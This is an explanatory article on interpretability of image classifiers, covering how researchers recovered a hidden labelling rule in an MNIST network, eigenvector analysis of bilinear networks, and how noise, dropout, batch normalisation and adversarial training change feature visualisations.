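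The distance is a constant minus twice the score, so a band of medium distances is also a band of medium scores. Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels along the edges of their strokes, so the match is close but not exact.

The recovered rule gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of images. A simple rule could do little better, because the network disagrees with Casper's labels on about 4.4% of the test images, so even a perfect statement of the secret rule would disagree with the network that often.

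### Ablation and resampling

A rule can match the labels without describing how the network computes them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that 48 neurons in the dense layer detect the 1, 31 detect the anti-1 and 121 do nothing useful. They tested this by intervening in the network.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set neurons to zero, which confusingly pushed nearly every image to label 1. The anti-1 detectors slightly lower the score for label 1 even when they detect nothing, and setting them to zero removed that effect. The researchers then set each neuron to its lowest value on any image in the dataset, which represents "nothing detected" better than zero does.

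This time the results matched the hypothesis. For images on the anti-1 side of the scale, disabling the anti-1 detectors cut accuracy to about 50%, while disabling the 1-detectors made almost no difference. On the other side, the effects were reversed. If the network could no longer detect one end of the scale, we would expect accuracy of about 50% there, because it would label nearly every image on that side 0, and that label should be correct for about half of them.

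The most demanding test was *causal scrubbing*, in which a researcher replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on a different image that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. The replacements followed three rules:

1. For the 121 useless neurons, the replacement came from any image at all.
2. For a detector that should have been inactive, it came from any other image for which that detector should be inactive.
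3. For a detector that should have been active, it came from an image with nearly the same score.

With all these replacements made at once, the network kept 93–94% of its original labels, as long as the scores in the third rule differed by no more than about 1%. Replacing everything at random would preserve only about half of the labels, because the two labels are almost equally common. A replacement image could show a different digit, so the result is strong evidence that these neurons respond to little besides the score. The remaining 6% or so of the network's behaviour is unexplained.

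### What the pictures contributed

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn say that principal component analysis and feature visualisation were their most useful tools, and that the interventions corrected slight misconceptions. The V in the principal component analysis suggested a scale with two ends, and the feature visualisations of the neurons gave the first indication of what was at each end. Without the visualisations, they would have had no obvious reason to try an inverted 1, which resembles nothing in the dataset. Searching for top-activating images had led to a 0 instead.

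But the pictures were compatible with many rules. The network might have been detecting 1s in general, vertical strokes, or one particular image. A picture of the input that most activated a neuron also couldn't show where the thresholds lay, how the network measured similarity, or that label 0 was the default for everything in the middle. The answers came from the weights, the plot and the comparison of candidate rules. The interventions then showed that the neurons with these pictures determined the label.

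The hint image also helped a lot, because it supplied the exact 1 that appears in the rule. Casper regrets providing it, since it enabled one person to find the labelling rule by experimenting with the network, without any mechanistic analysis. Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. He may be right, but with only the striped pictures, they would have had to find the right 1 among several thousand.

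Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. A companion challenge used a transformer that labelled pairs of numbers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained much of how it worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover its labelling rule, because the transformer seemed to interpolate between nearby examples instead of following a compact procedure. The MNIST network was therefore a favourable case in one respect, since what it had learned could be stated in a sentence. Casper's next competition concerned hidden triggers in ImageNet networks, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries by the time it closed in March 2024.

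### Reading the rule from the weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked on the same task with a network designed to be easier to interpret. A linear embedding of the image feeds a *bilinear layer*, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Another set of weights combines the neurons' values into the network's outputs. The network has no convolutions or ReLU.

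Leaving out biases for now, let neuron $a$ compute $(w_a \cdot x)(r_a \cdot x)$, and let $c_a$ be its weight in the chosen output. That output is then

$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(r_a\cdot x) = x^{\top} Q\,x , \qquad Q = \tfrac12\sum_a c_a\left(w_a r_a^{\top} + r_a w_a^{\top}\right) .$$

The matrix $Q$ lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. It is symmetric, so a standard theorem of linear algebra allows one to rewrite it in terms of perpendicular vectors $v_i$ of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with a number $\lambda_i$, its eigenvalue:

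$$x^{\top} Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

This is an exact restatement of what the layer computes. Take a single neuron that multiplies two pixels and doubles the result, giving $2x_1x_2$. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of 1 and −1, so the formula gives

$$2x_1x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The first term raises the output when the two pixels contain ink, and the second lowers it when they differ. Because the embedding is linear, a program can convert each eigenvector back into pixels and draw it, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. This requires no search, starting image or image prior.

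Squaring allows one eigenvector to represent both ends of Casper's scale. For a four-pixel target of (1, 1, 0, 0), the eigenvector could be $v$ = (½, ½, −½, −½), which is positive where the target has ink and negative elsewhere.

| Image | $v \cdot x$ | $(v \cdot x)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Complement (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Half of each (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| All ink (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

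The target and its complement give the same high response, and in images that mix the two, their contributions cancel out. Casper's network needed two groups of ReLU neurons to produce this pattern.

Pearce and colleagues applied the decomposition to the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs. They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or near zero. Its eigenvector looked like the target 1 in one colour on a background of the other, and could perform the task by itself. Two smaller eigenvectors also stood out, one of which seemed to penalise diagonal strokes. Pearce and colleagues attribute both to slight overfitting, and stronger regularisation removed them.

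The network also needed biases, because it has to compare the similarity with a threshold. Without them, it looked for other quadratic patterns in the training images that did not generalise well. A bias can be treated as an extra input that always equals 1, which turns each term into $\lambda(v\cdot x + c)^2$ for some constant $c$. The rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found fits this form neatly. Its band of medium scores is centred on about −49.2 and extends 18.7 to either side, so an image has the label 1 roughly when

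$$(s(x) + 49.2)^2 > 350 .$$

One squared term and one constant are therefore enough to express the whole rule.

Pearce and colleagues emphasise that their method needed neither the dataset nor a hint, which is an advantage over the earlier solution. However, they already knew the answer when they looked at the eigenvector, so their experiment tests whether the method can display a known rule, not whether a person would discover an unknown one. They also describe the rule as a high cosine similarity to the target or its complement. Casper's rule is slightly different because it uses L1 distance, which, unlike cosine similarity, does not correct for the overall strength of an image.

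The eigenvalues still show how much of the output each eigenvector picture accounts for, which the neuron pictures could not, so a researcher knows when it is safe to stop looking. On the ordinary ten-digit task, Pearce and colleagues found that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part of the digit. Networks trained from different random weights had similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

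The activation maximisation of 2009 searches for the input of fixed norm that most excites an output. For a bilinear layer without biases, that input is the output's leading eigenvector, if its eigenvalue is positive. The same vector with every sign reversed excites the output equally. Gradient ascent would end at one of the two, depending on where it started, so a researcher who ran it once could easily miss the other. It would also not reveal the remaining eigenvectors.

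Eigenvectors must be perpendicular to one another, but the features that a network uses need not be. When many eigenvalues are large, each eigenvector may therefore mix several features. Pearce and colleagues do not guarantee that an eigenvector has a single meaning.

### Why the method needs a different network

The decomposition does not work on Casper's original architecture. With ReLU and max pooling, the output is not a quadratic function of the pixels, so there is no single matrix $Q$ to decompose. Pearce and colleagues had to train a new, bilinear network. They showed that such a network can learn Casper's task with essentially one eigenvector, but they did not analyse the network that Casper released. Analysing an existing convolutional network would still require an approach more like Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's.

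An approximation can sometimes help. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) fitted quadratic functions to an ordinary ReLU network trained on MNIST. These functions explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, so their eigenvectors could serve as pictures of the original network. In a related test with linear approximations, they removed ten of the 784 directions in the images. The network's accuracy fell to near chance although people could still read the digits, so the approximations had captured features that the network relied on. However, the network had only one hidden layer and no convolutions, and they fitted the approximations to artificial images with the same averages and correlations as the digits.

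Convolutions do not in themselves prevent this kind of decomposition. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replaced each convolution and its ReLU with a product of two convolutions and obtained "eigenfilters", which act on small patches as ordinary filters do. They trained such networks to play simple video games, and the networks performed comparably to ReLU networks. For a maze-solving network, they report that two eigenfilters per channel preserved full performance. Keeping two removes nothing, however, because the product of two filters never has more than two nonzero eigenvalues.

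Deeper networks are harder to analyse, because each further bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, and a polynomial of degree four or eight has no equally simple list of eigenvectors. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) studied a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. Tracing the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels produced recognisable digits, which was possible because the first two layers were mostly linear. This would be harder in a deep network whose early layers were less linear. The network reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a similar one with ReLU.

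*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing two networks from their weights alone, which detected a planted trigger that comparisons on clean images missed. The method cannot be used to check whether Casper's network and its bilinear replacement compute the same function, including on images unlike any in MNIST, because it too requires bilinear or similar layers in both networks, and Casper's network lacks them.

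## How regularisation, noise and augmentation change the pictures

Two networks can classify digits equally well and still give different pictures because researchers trained them differently. Bilinear networks are useful for studying this because their eigenvector pictures need no search or image prior, so any difference between the pictures must come from the networks.

Most of these choices are forms of *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting chance details of its training images. At each training step, weight decay shrinks every weight slightly, and dropout switches off a random selection of units. Augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by shifting or rotating them.

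### Input noise and stray pixels

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks on the ten digits with different amounts of Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel. Without noise, the leading eigenvectors had large weights on scattered pixels near the edge of the frame, where digits rarely have ink. With more noise, the eigenvectors looked more like digits.

They measured noise on a scale where an average digit has a norm of about 0.3. Noise with a norm of 1, the highest level they tried, badly distorts a digit but leaves it recognisable. Test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% at the next two levels, then 97.8%, and 97.2% at the highest, so the network that produced the most digit-like pictures was the least accurate of the five.

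The stray pixels reflected a real fault in the network trained without noise. Pearce and colleagues made a mask from one of its eigenvectors, using only outer pixels that have ink in fewer than 1% of images. Adding this mask to the digits caused more errors than adding a randomly rearranged copy. Someone could have predicted this weakness from the pictures, but not from the test accuracy.

They also tried other common methods, and judged most of the results by eye:

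| Change in training | Effect on the eigenvector pictures | Stray pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the input | Fewer pixels with large weights, clearer strokes | Removed |
| Random pixels set to black or white | Harder to interpret, with lower accuracy | – |
| Noise in smooth patches (Perlin noise) | The worst of the three kinds of input noise | Remained |
| Gaussian noise on the activations | None that they could measure | – |
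| Dropout, even above 50% | None apparent | Remained |
| Weight decay | Little, but fewer eigenvectors mattered | – |
| Shifts of up to 7 pixels | Smoother, with one pattern repeated in several places | Remained, as smooth patches |
| Rotation | Broader strokes | Remained |
| Blurring | Slightly smoother | Remained, but blurred |

A simple case helps to explain why Gaussian noise removes stray pixels. Suppose that a linear unit predicts a number $y$ from an image $x$, and that training adds noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each pixel. The average squared error is then

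$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, a weight of 3 on it does not affect the error when there is no noise. With a noise variance of 0.25, the same weight adds 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to the average error, so training shrinks the weight.

This also suggests why smooth noise failed. If two neighbouring pixels have weights of 3 and −3, independent noise on each adds 18$\sigma^2$ to the error. Noise that changes both pixels by the same amount adds nothing, because the two effects cancel.

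### Noise compared with weight decay

Noise and weight decay produce different pictures in nonlinear networks, even though the extra term in the formula is the same as an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) compared the two in autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. Each autoencoder had 200 hidden units and was trained on 12×12 patches of photographs. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on the input, and the clean patch as the target, many units learned to detect edges at particular angles. With weight decay instead of noise, the filters showed local blobs at best, at all ten strengths tried from 0.0001 to 1.

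On MNIST, Vincent and colleagues started several autoencoders from the same random weights and set a different share of the input pixels to zero for each. With no pixels removed, most filters looked random and a few detected small blobs of ink. With more pixels removed, many filters changed from random patterns to blobs and then to strokes, often at the same position and angle. At the higher levels of removal, some filters detected loops and other parts of digits. The researchers had expected larger patterns, because a network missing half the pixels near a stroke has to rely on pixels further away.

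Pearce and colleagues report that noise "sparsifies" features, whereas Vincent and colleagues found that more noise made filters less local. These findings are compatible. In both studies, features learned without noise had weights scattered across the frame, and moderate noise concentrated those weights on strokes. In Vincent and colleagues' autoencoders, further noise made the strokes longer.

Weight decay is harder to assess, because the experiments on bilinear networks disagree. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) added noise to the inputs of every layer, with a standard deviation one third that of the inputs. This removed the large weights near the edge of the frame and raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay made the pictures less grainy but lowered accuracy, and using both methods gave the same accuracy as using neither. The later paper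 found that noise on the activations had no measurable effect, so the earlier pictures probably improved because of the noise on the pixels.

The later paper also concluded that weight decay hardly affects the eigenvectors. It measured how many pixels an eigenvector effectively uses with

$$\Big(\frac{\lVert v\rVert_1}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\Big)^2 ,$$

which is 2 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 4 for (1, 1, 1, 1). This measure ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling them leaves the score unchanged. It could therefore miss the reduction in graininess that the researchers had seen earlier.

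The same measure, applied to the eigenvalues, gives the effective number of eigenvectors. Weight decay lowered this number and input noise raised it. The paper's main text says that noise leaves fewer important eigenvectors, but the appendix it cites as evidence contains these measurements, which show the opposite. The measurements also match what one would expect from the mathematics. The variance that noise adds to the output grows with the square of each eigenvalue, so two eigenvalues of 1 add less variance than one eigenvalue of 2. For weight decay, a neuron can produce an eigenvalue of $\lambda$ by multiplying two weighted sums whose weight vectors each have a norm of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The squared weights add up to $2\lambda$, so splitting an eigenvalue does not reduce the penalty, and weight decay pushes a small eigenvalue down as strongly as a large one. Small eigenvalues therefore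 tend to disappear.

Noise helps a researcher inspect a whole network by making each picture easier to read, while weight decay helps by leaving fewer pictures to look at.

### Dropout on MNIST

Dropout made no visible difference to the bilinear networks, but it greatly changed the pictures in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), the paper that made the method widely known. *Dropout* compares two autoencoders trained on MNIST, each with 256 hidden ReLU units. One used dropout with a probability of 0.5, so each hidden unit was inactive for about half of the training steps. Both reconstructed test digits about equally well. No hidden unit in the network without dropout seemed to detect anything meaningful on its own, while the weights of the units trained with dropout looked like edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image.

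Srivastava and colleagues attribute the difference to *co-adaptation*, in which units learn to correct one another's errors. This can spoil the pictures. Suppose an output adds two linear units, with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) on two pixels. The second pixel dominates both pictures but has no effect on the output, because 5 and −5 cancel. If dropout removes one unit, the other's large weight produces a large error. Training with dropout therefore favours weights of (1, 0) for both units, which give the same output when both are active.

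The units' average activation also fell from about 2.0 to 0.7, and few units responded strongly to any one digit. This sparsity does not guarantee sharper pictures, however. When Srivastava and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines, the networks from which deep belief nets are built, dropout again made the activations sparser, but the features were coarser than the sharply defined strokes learned without it.

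The two-unit example suggests why dropout had so little effect in the bilinear networks. Srivastava and colleagues displayed the weights of individual hidden units, whereas an eigenvector picture describes an output, which sums the contributions of all the hidden neurons. If dropout mainly changes how the neurons divide up the work, the pictures of individual units can change completely while the eigenvector pictures stay the same. Switching off hidden neurons also adds no noise to blank pixels, so the stray weights there would remain.

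### Counting detectors with Network Dissection

Displaying weights works only for small or shallow networks, and judging by eye is slow. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored the channels of larger networks automatically. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. The method has four steps:

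1. Run every Broden image through the network and find the threshold that a channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for each concept.
4. Give the channel the label of the best-matching concept, if the match is good enough.

The measure of a match is intersection over union:

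$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|} ,$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the region that channel $k$ marks in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$. A channel counts as a detector if the value is above 0.04. This is a lenient standard. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000 and the overlap is 200, the score is 200 / 3,800 = 0.053. The channel is then a dog detector, although 80% of the pixels it marks are not on dogs. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

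A layer's score is its number of *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts its channels detect. A channel that responds to something clear but absent from Broden adds nothing to the score. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for channels that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few concepts simple enough to describe that layer's channels.

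Bau and colleagues also showed that the score measures something separate from accuracy. They replaced the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random perpendicular combinations of the same channels. The next layer could undo this rotation exactly, so no information was lost, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

### Training length, initialisation and batch normalisation

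For their training experiments, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet networks that classify 205 types of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. They changed one thing at a time and scored the last convolutional layer.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeats from new random weights | About 50.0% each | Similar numbers each time |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
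| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | Far fewer detectors |

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. Each step used 256 images, so this was roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Bau and colleagues found no sign that channels detected textures first and objects later, so a picture from early in training is not simply a cruder version of the final one.

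The repeats show how much the score varies by chance. Similar scores mean only that the layers contain similar numbers of detectors, and channel 12 may still detect different things in different repeats.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel's activations to a standard mean and spread within each batch of training images. It usually speeds up training, and here it slightly raised accuracy but made the channels much harder to label. Bau and colleagues suggest that it lets training rotate the channels into arbitrary combinations more easily, much as their random rotation did. They did not test this explanation, and it is not obviously right, because batch normalisation rescales each channel separately without mixing them. Networks with batch normalisation can still have interpretable channels, since ResNet-152, which uses it throughout, had more unique detectors than AlexNet, VGG-16 or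 Inception V1.

### Clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy

Network Dissection depends on a fixed list of concepts. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid this by using a second model to judge whether a unit's top-activating images resemble one another. SemanticLens crops each image to the part that mattered to the unit, then uses a model such as DINOv2 to turn the crop into a vector, so that images with similar content have similar vectors. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the vectors for one unit, its *clarity* is their average similarity:

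$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j) .$$

For *polysemanticity*, the program divides the images into two clusters, $A$ and $B$, and measures how much the clusters differ:

$$\text{polysemanticity}=1-\cos\Big(\sum_{i\in A}v_i,\ \sum_{i\in B}v_i\Big) .$$

*Redundancy* describes a whole layer. If $\vartheta_k$ is the average vector for unit $k$, redundancy is the average similarity between each of the $m$ units and its nearest match:

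$$\text{redundancy}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_k\max_{j\neq k}\cos(\vartheta_k,\vartheta_j) .$$

Suppose a unit's top images are two dogs with the vector (1, 0) and two cars with the vector (0, 1). Two of the six pairs match, so clarity is ⅓, and the clusters have nothing in common, so polysemanticity is 1. But four unrelated images would also give a polysemanticity of 1, with a clarity of 0. A high polysemanticity score therefore suggests two distinct meanings only if clarity is not very low.

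In user studies with more than 200 people, the scores for clarity, polysemanticity and similarity between units correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. However, both the studies and the scores used only real images, so the scores do not measure whether an image computed by activation maximisation would be easy to read.

Dreyer and colleagues then trained four networks on a small subset of ImageNet and scored the layer before the output, with all scores given as percentages. In one comparison they added dropout, switching off 40% of the units at each step. In another they added a sparsity penalty, which discourages large activations.

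| Network | Clarity: neither | Dropout | Sparsity | Redundancy: neither | Dropout | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 60.2 | 84.3 | 83.4 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 56.4 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 | 47.1 | 52.1 | 81.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5 | 39.6 | 48.0 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |

The sparsity penalty had the largest and most consistent effect. It raised clarity in every network and lowered redundancy in three of the four. It also reduced polysemanticity from 91.5% to 67.0% in ResNet-34, but barely reduced it in ResNet-50 or the plain VGG-13.

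The other training choices had smaller or less consistent effects:

- *Task complexity.* Networks trained to distinguish individual classes had clearer and less redundant units than networks that only separated animals from objects. The difference in clarity was 14.5 points for ResNet-50 but only 1.5 for VGG-13 with batch normalisation. Polysemanticity rose in three of the four networks.
- *Augmentation.* Random cropping and flipping raised the clarity of the plain VGG-13 from 34.3% to 41.8% but made little difference to the others. Adding rotation and changes in sharpness had no clear effect.
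- *Training length.* Most of the change came in the first 100 passes through the data. Redundancy fell with longer training, and clarity fell in three of the four networks. On the full ImageNet, by contrast, a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard one. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the small subset encouraged overfitting.

Small differences in these scores mean little, at least for ResNet-50. Its clarity with apparently identical default settings ranged from 44.3% to 47.7% across the comparisons. The same figure for the plain VGG-13 varied by only 0.4 points, so its 5.3-point gain from dropout is much more convincing.

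### Where the results agree and conflict

The two larger studies had similar results for batch normalisation. Dreyer and colleagues did not set out to test it, but their VGG-13 had lower clarity with it than without it in every setting except training without augmentation, where clarity was 35.6% with it and 34.3% without. Because the studies used different networks, images and measures, their similar results are fairly good evidence that batch normalisation can make units harder to interpret in older, simpler networks like these.

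The differing findings on augmentation do not necessarily conflict. A bilinear network without convolutions has to learn a stroke separately at each position, so shifted training images spread its features out. A convolutional network already applies each filter at every position. Clarity also depends on the content of real images, so it would not reveal a slight blurring of a unit's weights.

Results on dropout vary the most:

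| Study | What the researchers examined | Effect of dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Weights of hidden units in an autoencoder | Strokes and spots replaced unclear patterns |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Weights of hidden units in a Boltzmann machine | Coarser features |
| Bau and colleagues | Channels of AlexNet matched with labels | More object detectors, fewer texture detectors |
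| Dreyer and colleagues | Top-activating images in VGG-13 | Clearer but more redundant units |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Top-activating images in two ResNets | Little change |
| Pearce and colleagues | Eigenvectors of the outputs | No apparent change |

Differences in measurement explain part of this. Only the bilinear study examined outputs instead of individual units, and we would expect dropout to matter least for outputs. The measures also treat duplicates differently. If 50 units detect flamingo feathers, each can have high clarity, but together they count as one unique detector. Dropout encourages such duplicates, because a network with several copies of a feature can lose one and still detect the feature. Dropout could therefore raise clarity without increasing the number of concepts that Network Dissection finds.

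Dreyer and colleagues scored VGG-13 and the ResNets in the same way, so differences in measurement cannot explain why dropout changed only VGG-13. Such differences also cannot explain the opposite results for the autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine. The architecture or the training objective must matter in these cases, though nobody has isolated the cause. Dropout may not give clearer pictures in a new network, so it would be wise to check.

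### Changing the network or changing the search

None of these experiments used activation maximisation. Its search for an image uses several methods with names similar to those of training methods, but only the training methods change the network.

| Method | In training | In the search |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Shrinks the network's weights | Shrinks the pixel values of the computed image |
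| Noise | Alters the training images | Alters the computed image before the network processes it |
| Random shifts | Augment the dataset | Jitter the computed image |
| Blurring | Smooths the training images | Smooths the computed image or its gradient |

If someone trains the example network with input noise and also adds jitter to the search, a smoother picture could come from either change. Separating the two effects takes four sets of pictures, made by running the search with and without jitter on networks trained with and without noise. Training several copies of each network from different random starting weights, as in the AlexNet experiments, would also show how much the pictures vary by chance.

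The researcher must also decide which units to compare, because channel 5 in one network may not correspond to channel 5 in another. Vincent and colleagues reduced this problem by starting every network from the same weights. Dreyer and colleagues matched each unit with the most similar one in the other network. Matching can exaggerate how stable the units are, because every unit gets a match, even one whose feature has disappeared. The logits are easier to compare, because the logit for 3 means the same thing in every network.

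A comparison between networks can still be unfair when the search settings are identical. With an L2 penalty of strength 2.5 on the image, the preferred input of the two-input unit with weights (3, 4) was (0.6, 0.8). If weight decay halves the weights to (1.5, 2), the same penalty gives (0.3, 0.4), which is the same pattern at half the contrast. With a fixed norm of 1 instead of a penalty, both versions of the unit give (0.6, 0.8).

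## How adversarial training, training data and architecture change the pictures

Adding random noise to the training images made the pictures from bilinear networks clearer, but random noise is rarely the change that would harm a network most. *Adversarial training* searches for that change at every training step and teaches the network to withstand it. Researchers have obtained recognisable pictures from networks trained this way without using an image prior.

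### Training against the worst small change

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big] ,$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the image $x$, $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed for it, and $L$ is the loss for the correct label $y$. The inner problem resembles activation maximisation. The program takes a few gradient steps on the pixels, raising the loss instead of a unit's response, and pulls the image back whenever it strays further than $\varepsilon$ from the original. It then updates the weights in the usual way, using the altered image. With seven inner steps, a common choice, training takes about eight times as long.

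The size of a change can mean two things. An $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each pixel separately, while an $\ell_2$ limit applies to the norm of the whole change. For a linear unit with weights $w$, the worst change lowers the response by

$$\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 \;\;\text{(}\ell_\infty\text{ limit)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 \;\;\text{(}\ell_2\text{ limit)} ,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The earlier example of static, in which changes of 0.05 to 784 pixels shifted a weighted sum by 3.92, was an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Random noise is much weaker. On a 784-pixel image, a random change of norm $\varepsilon$ typically shifts the response by only about $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2/28$, because 28 is the square root of 784.

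### Gradients and pictures from robust networks

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. For ordinary networks, the plots looked like noise. For adversarially trained ("robust") networks, the plots followed edges and other features that a person would notice, without any smoothing. They then changed test images along these gradients, mostly by much more than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. Images changed using a robust network's gradients often came to look like another class, while those changed using an ordinary network's gradients looked like noisy versions of the original. They judged the results by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

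On MNIST, the loss in accuracy depended on the strength of the attack. The ordinary network classified 99.31% of unaltered test digits correctly. The table gives the other results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Largest change per pixel | Robust network, unaltered digits | Ordinary network, attacked digits | Robust network, attacked digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.36% | 29.45% | 95.05% |
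| 0.2 | 98.99% | 0.05% | 92.86% |
| 0.3 | 97.37% | 0.00% | 89.92% |

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, applied feature visualisation to ResNet-50 networks made robust by adversarial training, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3 on the perturbations. For a 224×224 colour photograph, this limit is equivalent to changing every value by about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. To visualise a unit in the last hidden layer, they started from a photograph or from noise and ran 200 steps of gradient ascent, with no penalty, blurring or jitter.

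For the ordinary network, the pictures were abstract patterns or looked much like the starting image. For the robust network they were recognisable, and different starting images led to the same concept, which also appeared in the unit's top-activating test images. Many of the units shown were chosen at random, so the result doesn't depend on picking attractive examples. Pictures from an ordinary VGG-16 remained harder to recognise even when the search included jitter and rotation.

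Adversarial training also improved inversion. Engstrom and colleagues started from one photograph and altered it to match the activations of a second. With the ordinary network, the activations nearly matched, but the image still looked like the first photograph. With the robust network, the image came to resemble the second photograph, even when that photograph's class was absent from the training data.

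Engstrom and colleagues say that such pictures come from the model alone, without added bias. But they also describe adversarial training as a way to impose a prior on what the network learns, so the prior is now applied during training instead of during the search. This makes the pictures more faithful to the network they came from, but that network is different from the ordinary one, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 57.9% rather than 76.1%. Someone who wants to understand a network already in use can't assume that a robust copy's pictures apply to the original.

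### Why the pictures become clearer

These two papers argue that people ignore tiny changes to an image, so a network that has learned to ignore them too should use features closer to ours. Another natural explanation is that robust networks cannot rely on the small high-frequency patterns that fill an unconstrained picture, though neither paper mentions frequencies.

Tsipras and colleagues also give a more specific account, based on a linear classifier that separates MNIST's 5s from its 7s. With ordinary training, it gave weight even to pixels that hardly differed between the two digits. With adversarial training, it used only pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold set by $\varepsilon$:

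$$\lvert\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]\rvert \ge \varepsilon ,$$

where $y$ is 1 for one digit and −1 for the other. If a pixel averages 0.6 in 7s and 0.5 in 5s, an attack of 0.2 easily reverses the difference, so the pixel is no longer worth using.

The same reasoning probably extends to frequencies. Fine detail in photographs is weak compared with broad areas of light and dark, so a small attack can swamp the information it carries. On this account, robust networks neglect high-frequency patterns because the patterns are weak in photographs, not because they are fine. An $\ell_2$ limit treats fine and broad waves of equal strength alike. If a researcher added a strong checkerboard to every MNIST image of a 3, which would be an easy test, the network should therefore still use the checkerboard after adversarial training, and it should appear in the picture for 3.

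The type of limit on the attack also matters. A two-input unit with weights (3, 4) has the same $\ell_2$ norm as one with weights (5, 0), so an $\ell_2$ attack lowers both responses by 5$\varepsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the first by 7$\varepsilon$ and the second by 5$\varepsilon$, so training against it favours weights concentrated on a few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and an objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the attack shrinks, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one with low complexity and a low average gradient $\ell_1$ norm.

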